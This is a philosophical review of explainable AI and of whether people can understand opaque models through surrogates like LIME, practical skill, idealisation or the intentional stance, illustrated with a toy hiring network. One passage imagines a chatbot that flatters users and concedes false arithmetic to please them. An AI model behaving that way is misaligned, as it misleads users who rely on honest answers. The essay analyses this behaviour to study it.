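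Rebera and colleagues also imagine a small business owner whose loan application an AI system rejects. The bank sends her a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. Its IT team then goes through many of the features, weightings and thresholds with her, but cannot say how parts of her application affected the result. Like an applicant with a complete list of the network's weights, she has plenty of computational detail but still does not know why the bank turned her down.

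In another version, the bank manager invites her to a meeting, explains the decision using details from her application, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. The owner may then be able to make sense of the decision even if she disagrees with the bank's criteria. The authors think this is partly because the manager has treated her with respect, and they doubt that an AI system can fully do that. If they are right, affected people need respect as well as understanding, though the manager's courtesy would be worth much less if the reasons she gave were false.

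Finding true reasons to give may be difficult. Khalili made up his sample answers to show what a qualitative explanation looks like. A real dating app might give a couple's disagreement about children as the reason for its prediction when the prediction actually depended on how slowly they reply to each other's messages. Developers can test for this without following every computation, for instance by checking whether the prediction changes when they change the couple's answers about children. This supports Khalili's view that developers can obtain explanations without detailed knowledge of the system. However, according to Rebera and colleagues, current tools only approximate how opaque systems make decisions, and even establishing whether a system uses a particular factor may be hard.

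In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor proposes working out what an explanation must be like from the reasons people should have access to one. Khalili similarly starts from what users need for their moral lives. But Taylor observes that these reasons often seem to demand explanations that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems. If so, in some cases nobody will be able to provide what Khalili says people need, and his argument then implies that we should not use the system for those decisions.

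Even a true explanation may not be a safe basis for someone's plans. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque, although Peters later compared networks with human minds in his reply to Koskinen. A recruiter who tells an applicant, "We rejected you because you have no certificate," puts herself under some pressure to act consistently with that reason when the applicant returns with one. Explaining a network's decision puts no such pressure on the network, and the certificate may count for nothing after the next round of training. Before spending a year getting a certificate, the applicant should ask the employer to promise that it will still count.

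## Can understanding consist in skill at building or using a system?

Suppose a careers adviser helps people apply to an employer that uses the toy hiring network. The employer tells applicants their scores, and after a few hundred applications the adviser becomes good at raising scores. When the applicant with nine years of experience asks him for help, he suggests leaving a one-year job off her CV. The network then counts eight years and gives her a score of 0.60, which is enough for an interview. The adviser cannot explain why this works or even state a rule for what to cut. He looks at a CV and senses what should go.

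He has no explanation of the scores in technical or ordinary words. If he still understands the network, his understanding is pragmatic and lies in his skill. This is probably the best candidate for understanding without any explanation. One could reply to Lipton's examples that the person had an unspoken explanation, but that reply is less tempting when we know only that someone is good at something.

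### Prediction and control

The philosopher Johannes Lenhard argued that understanding can consist in a kind of skill in "Surprised by a Nanowire", a 2006 paper about computer simulations. De Regt and Dieks had already connected understanding with skill, but they meant skill at using intelligible theories to explain things. *Deep Learning as Method-Learning* (Kieval and Westerblad, 2024) describes Lenhard's view as requiring neither the theory nor the explanation. The simulations he studies are opaque because modellers piece them together from many choices made for practical reasons. Working with such a simulation makes modellers familiar enough with it to make predictions, develop design rules, and build devices that work. Lenhard thinks this is a form of understanding, even if nobody has a theoretical grasp of what happens in the simulation.

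For example, an engineer might use a simulation to design the hull of a ship. After enough runs, she can tell which changes to the bow will reduce drag, and her ships move through the water as she expected. She can predict and control the result even though she can't say why the water flows as it does.

Prediction and control can be easy, though. A three-year-old can control a television with a remote and predict that the big red button will turn it off. If pragmatic understanding is worth having, it must require more than this kind of prediction and control.

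### Grasping a method

Bengson (2017), in *The Unity of Understanding*, thinks that a person with practical understanding grasps a method, and that this grasp guides what she does. She doesn't need to have an explanation of why the method works. A baseball travels too fast for a batter to follow it continuously with his eyes, so good batters repeatedly look ahead to where the ball will be. Research shows that expert batters do not know they do this. Many carpenters sand wood with a stroke that cuts the fibres instead of breaking them, without knowing that this is what makes the surface smooth.

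Some philosophers deny that people understand what they are doing if they can do it well but cannot explain it. John Greco accepts that a star gymnast who cannot explain her backflip does not understand how it is done. Bengson thinks a theory that implies this leaves out some of the clearest cases of understanding.

Bengson holds that skill requires more than knowing how to do something. A beginner may know how to use a fretsaw, a saw with a thin blade for cutting curves, but an expert has a better conception of the method. She knows how the steps fit together, for instance that she should follow a turn of the blade with several short pull strokes. She also knows which methods are quicker and which suit maple. This conception lets her cope when the wood is damp or the blade is blunt. Bengson says it can be implicit, and that the connections in it are not always or mainly explanatory.

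The batter is a better example than the woman with the saw, who probably has plenty of small explanations, such as that a blunt blade makes the cut rough. But the batter understands how to bat, which is the kind of case Lipton had set aside as too easy. The disputed question is whether someone who knows how to get results from a network thereby understands *the network*.

### Why ability is not enough

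Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, answers that he does, under certain conditions. A person has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if

1. she has the skills to manipulate the system or its parts robustly and successfully to achieve her goals, and
2. she is responsible for having gained those skills, so that she deserves praise for them.

Stuart does not require her to grasp a method. He cites a four-year study of ecologists in which the philosopher Luana Poliseli found that scientists often develop skills before anyone has made the corresponding methods explicit. This is unsurprising, since somebody has to master a new method by experiment before anyone can write down its steps. Bengson could reply that the ecologists had an implicit conception of the method, but it is then hard to say how having that conception differs from having the skill.

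Other philosophers identify pragmatic understanding with ability. Stuart thinks this counts too many things as understanding. On one account of ability, you are able to do whatever you would do if you tried. Someone with perfect eyesight is then able to see more than someone who is slightly short-sighted, but Stuart questions whether she understands anything more. She has more details available, but someone standing in an archive also has a lot of history available without understanding any of it.

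Stuart takes his distinction between skill and mere ability from the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, who holds that people also have some control over how they use a skill. She separates skill from mere know-how too, since a few swimming lessons may teach you how to swim without making you a skilled swimmer.

The requirement that understanding earn praise is less convincing. Linda Zagzebski points out that people understand a stop sign with almost no effort. Stuart replies that this may be a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding, which earns no praise and interests philosophers of science less. But suppose one adviser masters the hiring network in an afternoon and another takes a year to become equally good. The slower adviser may deserve more praise, but he does not seem to understand the network any better.

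Stuart offers two versions of his definition. The externalist version requires only that you have the skills and are responsible for them. The internalist version also requires you to correctly recognise that you have them. Suppose a scientist is very good at building AI models of the climate but believes she is bad at it, because years of bias against people like her have damaged her confidence. She has pragmatic understanding on the externalist version but not on the internalist one. Stuart does not choose between them. But the internalist version is more useful for someone deciding whether to rely on an opaque system, because a person who misjudges her own skill won't know when to trust it.

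The adviser meets the externalist definition, at least to some degree. He manipulates the network by editing CVs, he usually succeeds, and he learned to do it by practising. It is less clear whether a recruiter who can only predict the scores meets it, because she isn't manipulating anything.

Stuart also argues that explanatory understanding often depends on skill, because using the concepts in a scientific explanation takes practice. He may well be right, but this does not show that skill can replace the explanation, since understanding could require both.

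### The builders of AlphaFold2

Kieval and Westerblad look for pragmatic understanding among people who build networks. Their case study is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape determines what the protein does. Biologists know the amino acid sequences of a vast number of proteins but have measured the shapes of far fewer.

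Anyone who builds a network has to give it an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some patterns and not others, because the training examples alone never determine what the network should do with a new case. Suppose all the examples for a hiring network are applicants with between two and six years of experience, and their scores start at 0.30 and rise by 0.10 a year. A straight line fits these examples perfectly and gives 1.00 to an applicant with nine years. The toy network also fits them perfectly, but gives her 0.55.

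Kieval and Westerblad examine three choices that gave AlphaFold2 suitable biases. One was to use self-attention, a mechanism that other researchers had developed for language. It lets a network learn which items in a sequence are relevant to each other, however far apart they are, whereas many networks for images favour items that are close together. The builders chose it because amino acids that are far apart on the chain may touch once the protein has folded, and related proteins contain evidence of which ones do. For example, if two touching amino acids have opposite charges, their attraction helps hold the protein together. When a mutation reverses one charge, there is evolutionary pressure for another mutation to reverse the other. So if two positions tend to change together across related proteins, they probably touch.

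Another choice concerns distances. AlphaFold2 builds up a description of how far each amino acid is from every other. For any three points A, B and C in space,

distance(A, C) ≤ distance(A, B) + distance(B, C).

If A is 4 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A cannot be 12 units from C. The builders designed the network to process amino acids in threes whenever it updates a distance, which steers it towards distances that could all belong to one real object.

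The remaining choice concerns rotation. A protein is still the same protein if you turn it upside down. Let *x* be the positions of the amino acids, *R* a rotation, and *f* a step in which the network adjusts the positions. The builders designed these steps so that

*f*(*Rx*) = *R f*(*x*),

which means that turning the protein and then adjusting it gives the same result as adjusting it and then turning it. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. Because of it, the network does not have to treat every orientation of a protein as a new problem. Earlier programs used rules from physics to repair inconsistent structures, but AlphaFold2 learned from data how to move the pieces.

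Kieval and Westerblad think that the builders made these choices by applying principles they had learned from experience with networks. One might be to use self-attention when distant parts of a sequence affect each other. Another might be to build any constraint that every correct answer must satisfy into the way the network learns. People can follow such principles without being able to state them. The principles give builders good grounds to expect success with new proteins, so a network like AlphaFold2 is more than a "kludge", a contraption that happens to work.

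According to Kieval and Westerblad, this understanding does not reduce to explanation or depend on it. People use it to decide what to do rather than to explain why something happened, and they can acquire it when no explanation is available. For example, in 2017 Zhang and colleagues argued from experiments that traditional statistical theory does not explain why very large networks do so well on new examples, but developers kept learning by trial and error which designs work. Kieval and Westerblad accept that a theory would be useful, and they expect this practical knowledge to help researchers develop one.

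The trial and error supports their claim better than AlphaFold2 does. AlphaFold2's builders could answer many "why" questions. For example, they could have explained their use of self-attention in terms of charges, mutations and amino acids that touch. But they could not follow the computation that led from a particular sequence to a particular shape. So they could do without a full technical explanation of each output, but they relied on many explanations of proteins and of their own design. A trick that improves a network for no known reason would be a purer example of understanding without explanation, though it would be odd to say that someone who knows only the trick understands very much.

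Kieval and Westerblad also quote the philosopher John Dewey, who observed that after a success we may see *that* an action and a result are connected without seeing *how*. He says we must then analyse what lies between them to "bind together cause and effect", which sounds a lot like looking for an explanation.

Stuart has a different worry about their account. If pragmatic understanding is a set of principles, someone who has never built a network could memorize them and still be unable to build a protein predictor. Something else would have to connect the principles to successful action, and Stuart thinks this would be either a grasp of the principles or further skill.

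### Understanding the world with a network

AlphaFold2's builders understand how to predict the shape of a protein, but the biologists who use it may not understand why a protein has that shape. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity limits this second kind of understanding less than link uncertainty does, meaning a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

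She supports this with cases where ignorance about a program does no harm. A climate model may need the factorial of 7, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. Programmers can program this calculation in several ways, and a climate scientist does not need to know which one they chose. Similarly, in Schelling's model of segregation, a resident moves if more than 70 per cent of the neighbours are of the other type. Nobody knows in advance which residents will move where, but this does not affect what we learn from the model.

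Räz and Beisbart think Sullivan's claim is true only if "understanding" means something rather weak. Beisbart repeats the objection in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), arguing that the networks Sullivan discusses may improve our objectual understanding by revealing connections but do not explain what they predict. The comparison with factorials is also doubtful. A short rule defines the factorial of any number, and Schelling's rule fits in a sentence, but nobody has a short rule for what a large network computes. Its opacity is therefore more than ignorance of how a computer carries out a familiar task.

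Beisbart tests the claim with what he calls the "simple setting", in which a scientist trains a network, runs it, and gets a correct prediction. In 2021 researchers trained networks to forecast the weather, using almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Suppose such a network predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why there will be a thunderstorm, the scientist needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She must accept it, have good grounds for accepting it, and be able to reason with it. The network gives her only this argument:

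1. Today's weather has certain features.
2. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's in the way that the network computes.
3. Therefore, there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow.

The premises may be true, but they don't include any law, cause or mechanism. The scientist cannot tell whether the network has learned the real causes of storms. A conventional simulation can be just as hard to follow step by step, but its makers know that they built in the equations that govern how air flows.

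A network that Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of the planets in 2023 seems to be an exception, because they recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had already built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

Beisbart also considers a scientist who has run a network so many times that she can anticipate when it will predict a storm. This is the kind of skill Lenhard values. Beisbart grants that she has some objectual understanding of the weather, but denies that she understands why storms occur, because her skill is not based on an explanation. She could answer questions about other conditions by running the network again, but he thinks any understanding would then belong to her and the computer together.

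Skilful use of a model can still help people *find* an explanation. Beisbart describes a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger ran a machine learning model of the Earth's temperature twice, with and without human influence on the climate. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influence. This suggests that people are at least partly responsible for the warming, if the model is accurate and no other cause changes along with the human one. Researchers need some prior knowledge of the climate to check these conditions, but they don't need to know the details of the model's computation.

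Sullivan is right that we can learn about the world from an opaque model when we have evidence connecting the two. Beisbart argues that the evidence may show only that the model tracks a correlation, which does not explain why anything happens. Kieval and Westerblad could accept this. They claim that builders can have pragmatic understanding even where a model cannot be used to answer explanatory questions. On that view, the builders understand how to make good predictions but not why the predictions come true.

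### Luck and habit

If pragmatic understanding consists in skill, we need some way to tell skill from luck. Suppose half of all applications reach 0.60, and 1,000 advisers each predict ten results by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all ten right is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

so about one adviser will look like an expert. The same thing can happen to developers. If hundreds of teams try different designs, the winning team may believe it has learned a principle when it has only been fortunate. More cases will usually expose this.

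Habit is harder to detect because it can work for years. Imagine an adviser who always cuts a year of experience from his clients' CVs. This helps the applicant with nine years, and the adviser does well as long as most of his clients are like her. Then he does the same for a client with five years, whose CV a skilled adviser would have left alone. The client's score falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and he loses his interview. Stuart's definition excludes this adviser because his success is not robust, and Bengson would say that his grasp lacks generality.

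An adviser who copes with every kind of CV is clearly responding to whatever the scores depend on. He may still have no explanation, just as the batter adjusts to different pitches without knowing how. But batters face thousands of pitches and see at once whether they have hit the ball, while people who use opaque systems often lack such feedback on what matters most to them. A recruiter sees every score, so she can become skilled at predicting the network's output. But she never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job, which makes it much harder to become skilled at using the network to find good employees. Stuart defines skill relative to a goal, so she may have pragmatic understanding for predicting the scores but not for finding good employees, or the reverse.

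### When the network changes

Suppose the employer retrains the toy network, and the score becomes

score = 0.30 + 0.05 × (first neuron).

The applicant with nine years of experience would now get 0.65 with her full CV. Another adviser, who has learned that the old network scored six years of experience highest, cuts three years from the applicant's CV. The old network would have given the shortened CV 0.70, but the new one gives it 0.50.

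An explanation can go out of date just as a skill can, so someone who could explain the old network would make the same mistake if nobody told her about the change. But if she heard about the update, she would know to check whether long experience still lowers the score. An adviser who works by feel would have to start practising again, and his clients would get worse advice while he relearned the system.

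How much of a skill survives an update to the system depends on how general the skill is. Stuart wants to focus on skills of medium generality, such as playing the guitar, as opposed to playing one particular guitar. An adviser who has learned how to find out what raises the scores in any hiring network has such a skill, and it should survive most updates. AlphaFold2's builders should also keep much of their skill, because the geometry of three points won't change, even if somebody finds a better way to build it into a network.

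### People who only receive the decision

An applicant who applies once a year has little chance to become skilled. Stuart says that people can teach each other skills, but that mastering one takes practice. The adviser can tell her which job to leave off her CV, and following his advice may get her an interview, but she will not understand the network any better.

Perhaps the applicant doesn't need the skill herself. Stuart suggests that a laboratory can have pragmatic understanding if some of its members have the relevant skills and some are responsible for having them. Crediting the whole laboratory makes sense when its members work together towards the same results. But the applicant isn't a member of the employer's team, and the employer may use its skill with the network against her interests.

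Skill is also a poor basis for a complaint. She could get very good at raising her score without learning whether the network treats people with long careers fairly. If the adviser worked out that scores fall after six years and told her, she would have something to object to, but he would have given her an explanation.

The employer could give applicants a copy of the network so they can practise with different CVs. After an evening with it, many would probably be better at getting a high score. Some would also notice that adding years of experience eventually lowers the score, and they could then ask the employer why it should.

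## Can a simplified or literally false picture of a system give understanding of it?

Suppose the applicant with nine years of experience tests applications on a copy of the toy network. She leaves out one year, then a second, and her score rises by 0.05 each time. She concludes that more experience lowers an applicant's score. This is false as a general description, because applicants with between two and six years gain from every extra year, but it is true of her and answers her question.

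Most descriptions of a network in ordinary words are much simpler than the computation it performs, and anyone who took them literally would get something wrong.

### Fitting a surrogate

Software can do the applicant's experiments for her. It alters an input many times, records what the opaque model does, and fits a simple model to the results. Researchers call the simple model a surrogate. One well-known method is LIME, which Peters recommended to developers in his reply to Koskinen. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes roughly how it works:

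1. Take the input whose output someone wants explained, such as a loan application that a bank rejected.
2. Make many altered copies of it, for example with a different salary or a different total debt.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Report which features matter most in the formula.

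For the applicant with nine years, suppose the copies have 7, 8, 10 and 11 years. The toy network gives them 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, and it gives her 0.55. All five scores lie on the line

score = 1.00 − 0.05 × years.

This line is a perfect surrogate for applicants like her, but it leaves out both neurons and the rise in scores up to six years. It gives an applicant with two years a score of 0.90, while the network gives him 0.30.

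A single line for everybody does worse. Take one applicant for each whole number of years from two to ten. The straight line that best fits their scores is about

score = 0.383 + 0.025 × years.

This surrogate gives the applicant with nine years of experience a score of 0.61, which would have got her an interview, and suggests that more experience would help her. It gets the decision wrong for everyone with five years or more. Developers can use a more flexible surrogate, such as a short decision tree, but any tree small enough to read has far too few branches to match all the bends in a large network.

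Surrogates can still be very useful. Fleisher recounts an example from the inventors of LIME, in which a program reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. LIME showed that the program was relying on snow in the background, which happened to appear with wolves in its training examples. People could then see, without following the program's computation, that it would fail on a wolf in a green field.

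### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should stop relying on surrogate explanations for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a surrogate always matched the black box, people could use the surrogate alone, so any surrogate they need alongside a black box differs from it somewhere. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

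A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But criminal history and age correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a model that uses only criminal history and age. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a model. The recruiter who predicted the toy network's scores from applicants' ages made the same kind of mistake. Rudin would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

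Her own solution is to build models that people can read. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She has also proposed that people use a black box for a high-stakes decision only if they first prove that no readable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions.

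Rudin is clearly right about cases where a readable model does as well as an opaque one. Nobody needs a false picture when the true one is available, so an employer with the toy network should publish the formula. But according to Fleisher, many developers think opaque networks are significantly more accurate at some tasks, such as recognising images and translating. For these tasks, people still have to decide how useful a surrogate is.

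The claim that a surrogate "must be wrong" is also less damaging than it sounds, because a surrogate that is wrong somewhere can still be right about the person who asked. The line for the applicant with nine years predicts badly for beginners but is exactly right about what happens if she leaves out a year. She still needs some assurance that the surrogate is right about her case, and an overall figure of 90 per cent does not give her that. The example about race is more serious, because such a surrogate could predict every decision correctly and still give a false reason for all of them.

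### Gases, bats and black boxes

Other critics say that surrogates offer only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher restates their objection as an argument:

1. A surrogate computes something different from the model it is supposed to explain.
2. A surrogate sometimes disagrees with that model.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding.
4. Therefore, surrogates give no significant understanding.

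He admits that surrogates have both faults but argues that they can still give understanding, because good scientific models have the same faults. The simplest theory of gases treats the particles as if they did not affect one another, though they do, and its predictions are poor at high pressure. Yet a student who learns it understands much better why heating a closed container of gas raises the pressure.

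Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealisations. Fleisher lists three ways they help. First, they make a model simple enough to use. Second, they show which factors matter little, as when physicists set the forces between particles to zero to show that these forces hardly affect a gas's pressure. Third, they let scientists concentrate on one pattern among many. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with bats that have failed to feed. To explain how this habit could have evolved, biologists use a model in which the bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and form an infinite population. These assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

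Fleisher thinks LIME helps in the same three ways. Its formulas are simple, it gives unimportant features a weight of zero, and it concentrates on small changes, the kind an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

The comparison is least convincing for flagging. Physicists know that forces between particles exist, choose to ignore them, and can work out when this is safe. A zero in a LIME report comes out of a fitting procedure, and an applicant who reads that her schooling had no effect will take this as fact, not as a helpful exaggeration. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) similarly says that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it is false.

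Surrogates are easier to test than models of bats, because a developer can run a network on a million invented applicants and see where the surrogate fails, while biologists cannot rerun evolution. An employer that has the network can therefore look for the surrogate's limits without waiting for real applicants to reveal them. The applicant does not have the network, so she depends on the employer to run these tests and tell her the results.

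Fleisher thinks people should judge surrogates as they judge scientific models, partly by how well they predict. He concedes that many may currently fail by this standard. LIME and SHAP, for instance, can pick out different features as most important for the same decision.

### Felicitous falsehoods

Fleisher believes that a good surrogate explains a model's decision. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, recommends that researchers aim for understanding of opaque models rather than explanations. He argues that an explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, and nobody can trace a network's decision to its true causes, while understanding has a less strict standard of truth.

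Páez draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". In her view, a model can be "true enough" for a purpose if it departs from the truth only in ways that do not matter for that purpose. Páez compares such a model to a subway map, which shows the wrong distances between stations to make it easy for passengers to read, but still has to include every line and station.

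Páez even doubts that understanding *why* something happened always requires the truth. He discusses a man who thinks vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring caused the fire. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard says this man does not understand why his house burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's physics is, strictly speaking, false, but it would be absurd to conclude that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

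However, the man is wrong about the cause of the fire, whereas the engineer may be right that a cracked beam brought down the bridge. She only uses a slightly inaccurate theory to work out what the crack did. Her case shows that someone can understand why a thing happened while relying on false background assumptions, but not that a false explanation of why it happened is good enough. Strevens, who holds that understanding requires a correct explanation, can accept this, because on his theory of idealisation scientists may distort whatever makes no difference to what they are explaining.

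Páez therefore gives up less than he seems to. If an applicant learns from a surrogate that her last three years of experience lowered her score, she knows why she was not invited. Páez might not call this an explanation, but it is a true reason stated in ordinary words.

Páez accepts a useful but false surrogate model only if it fits the original model well enough, its users can understand it, and they learn where it breaks down. He is also wary of methods that only relate inputs to outputs, in which he includes LIME. These methods give what psychologists call functional understanding. For example, someone can know that an alarm clock is beeping because its owner set it, yet know nothing about its circuits. Páez compares relying on this kind of understanding to trusting an oracle, because someone who has only functional understanding cannot tell whether the patterns they have seen will hold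 when the data change.

His worry about changing data is reasonable, but it also applies to the surrogates he prefers. A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs, like LIME's formula, only relates inputs to outputs. The tree may cover more cases, but it shows no more of what goes on inside the network.

### Harmless and misleading distortions

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. Sullivan contrasts this model with the gas law, which also contains falsehoods. The institute's model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption about roads had to be dropped.

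She applies Strevens's rule to surrogates to separate good idealisations from bad ones. Ignoring the forces between particles in a hot, thin gas is harmless because they have almost no effect on its pressure. But it would not be harmless to ignore how far road pollution travels, since that greatly affects who is responsible for it.

Sullivan considers several ways to test a surrogate against this rule. The most obvious is to check that it gives the same output as the model for every input. In one set of tests, the best method approached only 85 per cent agreement, and LIME often did worse. Even a surrogate that agreed perfectly with the model could still use race when the model doesn't.

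Another of Sullivan's tests could expose a surrogate that relies on the wrong features. The test is to remove from the input everything the surrogate treats as irrelevant and check whether the model's decision stays the same. If a surrogate for COMPAS relies on race and ignores criminal history, but COMPAS itself relies on criminal history, removing that history will change some of the decisions and the surrogate will fail. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test. She doubts that LIME and SHAP would reliably pass, since researchers have made both hide the feature that mattered most.

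Small errors can mislead too. For example, an applicant with six years of experience might score 0.70, while copies of her application with five and seven years score 0.60 and 0.65. The best-fitting straight line through these three points rises by 0.025 a year and is within 0.05 of every score. Someone relying on that line would expect another year of experience to raise her score, but it would lower it by 0.05.

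Whether a distortion is harmless also depends on who is asking. The line for the applicant with nine years of experience is accurate enough to help her rewrite her CV, but it would badly mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the network disadvantages people at the start of their careers.

Even a surrogate with no harmful distortions describes only the network. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* points out that a surrogate approximates a model, which in turn approximates the world. One can check that the surrogate matches the model and that the model predicts well, but neither check shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces its results. If the hiring network is accurate and gives lower scores after six years, the employer has a hypothesis about long careers but needs other evidence to test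 it.

### Explaining a machine as we explain a person

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend surrogates much as Peters defended opaque systems, by pointing out that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements either. They also cite a study in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had images highlighting what had influenced the system than when they had the black box alone. This is a good reason to show radiologists the highlighted images, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the system, because they may simply have looked where the images were highlighted.

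Hatherley and colleagues take the comparison with human experts from a 2019 paper by John Zerilli and colleagues. Khalili reports that Zerilli and colleagues also think we should justify the decisions of neural networks at the level we use for people, whose actions we justify by citing their beliefs and desires and hardly ever by describing their brains. They call this level the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

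Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. For example, it is far quicker to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are than by studying its circuits or code. If its queen is under attack, one expects it to move or defend the queen. For Dennett, talk of beliefs and aims is appropriate because it predicts successfully, so nobody has to find a desire to win in the code.

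Khalili agrees that describing a network's weights seldom helps to justify a decision, but he sees no need to attribute beliefs or aims to the network either. In his example, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest price if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. This statement is about driving and prices, and saying that the system "believes" it would add nothing to the explanation.

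He is right about this example, and the metaphor can do harm. Suppose someone says the toy network thinks people with long careers get bored. An adviser who takes this seriously may tell the applicant with nine years of experience to write an enthusiastic covering letter. The letter cannot help her, because the network's only input is years of experience.

Zerilli and colleagues could reply that the insurer's statement does not yet justify anything. The driver learns what would have lowered her price, but not why driving at night should matter. To judge that, she needs to know that the price is meant to reflect her risk of an accident, and that night driving is riskier. This is a fair point about justification, but the aim is the insurer's, so Khalili can mention it without attributing any aims to the machine.

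A better reply is that his example is unusually simple. The insurance system turns a few facts about a driver into a price, so a handful of statements like this one covers most of what she wants to know. But nobody could prepare for a game of chess with a list of statements such as "had the pawn been one square further forward, the program would have moved its rook". The assumption that the program is trying to win applies even to positions nobody has seen before. So it makes sense to attribute aims to a system that reaches the same result by many different routes, but there is little point when a sentence about the inputs is enough.

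### The character of a chatbot

A language-model chatbot is more like the chess program than the insurance system, because people can type almost anything into it. Users often call such chatbots cautious, cheerful or eager to please, as if they had a character. By Dennett's standard, a description like this is worth using if it helps people predict what the chatbot will do in situations they haven't tried.

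Suppose a chatbot praises a poor business plan and then a dull poem. One user concludes that it wants to please people. Another thinks it merely has a habit of praising whatever people show it. Both descriptions fit its behaviour so far, but they lead to different predictions. If someone writes that she will be grateful only for harsh criticism, a chatbot that wants to please should criticise her work harshly, whereas one with a habit of praise should praise it as usual. If someone insists that 7 × 8 is 54, a chatbot that wants to please may well give in, but a habit of praising people's work gives no reason to expect this. After enough of these tests, the users can see whether the first description correctly predicts anything that the second does not.

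Anyone who describes a chatbot as having a character has to predict its replies beforehand, because afterwards almost any reply can seem to fit. If a chatbot described as eager to please criticises a poem, someone can still say that it was trying to please the poet in the long run. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which concerns a system for spotting fake reviews, warns of faithful explanations that nobody can use and of friendly stories with only a weak connection to what the model did. The second danger is greater for descriptions of character because they are so easy to use.

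A word like "careful" also leads us to expect what we would expect of a careful person. We expect a careful pharmacist to be as careful on the telephone as at the counter, but a chatbot might be careful about doses when asked in English and careless when asked in Welsh. In that case, "careful" is like the line for the applicant with nine years, accurate near the cases that produced it and unreliable elsewhere. People can find some of these limits by testing, but they have to test again after the developer retrains the model.

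A description of a chatbot's character that passes such tests offers a modest explanation as well as a prediction. "It agreed with you because it tends to side with the user" explains about as much as "the glass broke because it was fragile". But the first explanation also implies that the chatbot might have answered differently if the user had not revealed her opinion, so next time she can ask without revealing it.

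## How well do people predict opaque systems without technical explanations?

Someone who calls a chatbot eager to please is predicting what it will do. Most accounts of understanding without technical detail rely in part on such predictions. In de Regt's account, scientists foresee what follows from a theory; in Khalili's, users foresee how a decision will affect their plans; and in Stuart's, skilled operators get the results they aim for. Experiments on whether people can predict opaque systems have had mixed results.

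### Guessing the output

The standard test measures "simulatability", which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs given its explanations. In one version, forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In the other, counterfactual simulation, she also sees the output, and predicts the model's output for a changed input. For example, she might see that the toy network gave 0.55 to an applicant with nine years of experience, then predict the score if the applicant had eight.

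A high score means little by itself. If an employer rejects 80 per cent of applicants, someone who predicts a rejection every time will be right 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the network. Researchers therefore often compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The accuracy without it matters here too, because it shows how far people get with only examples or their own expectations.

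### Pricing apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most of them with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, for some people and eight for others. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The two models agreed about ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed for those. After practising on ten apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

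People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were worst, behind even people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

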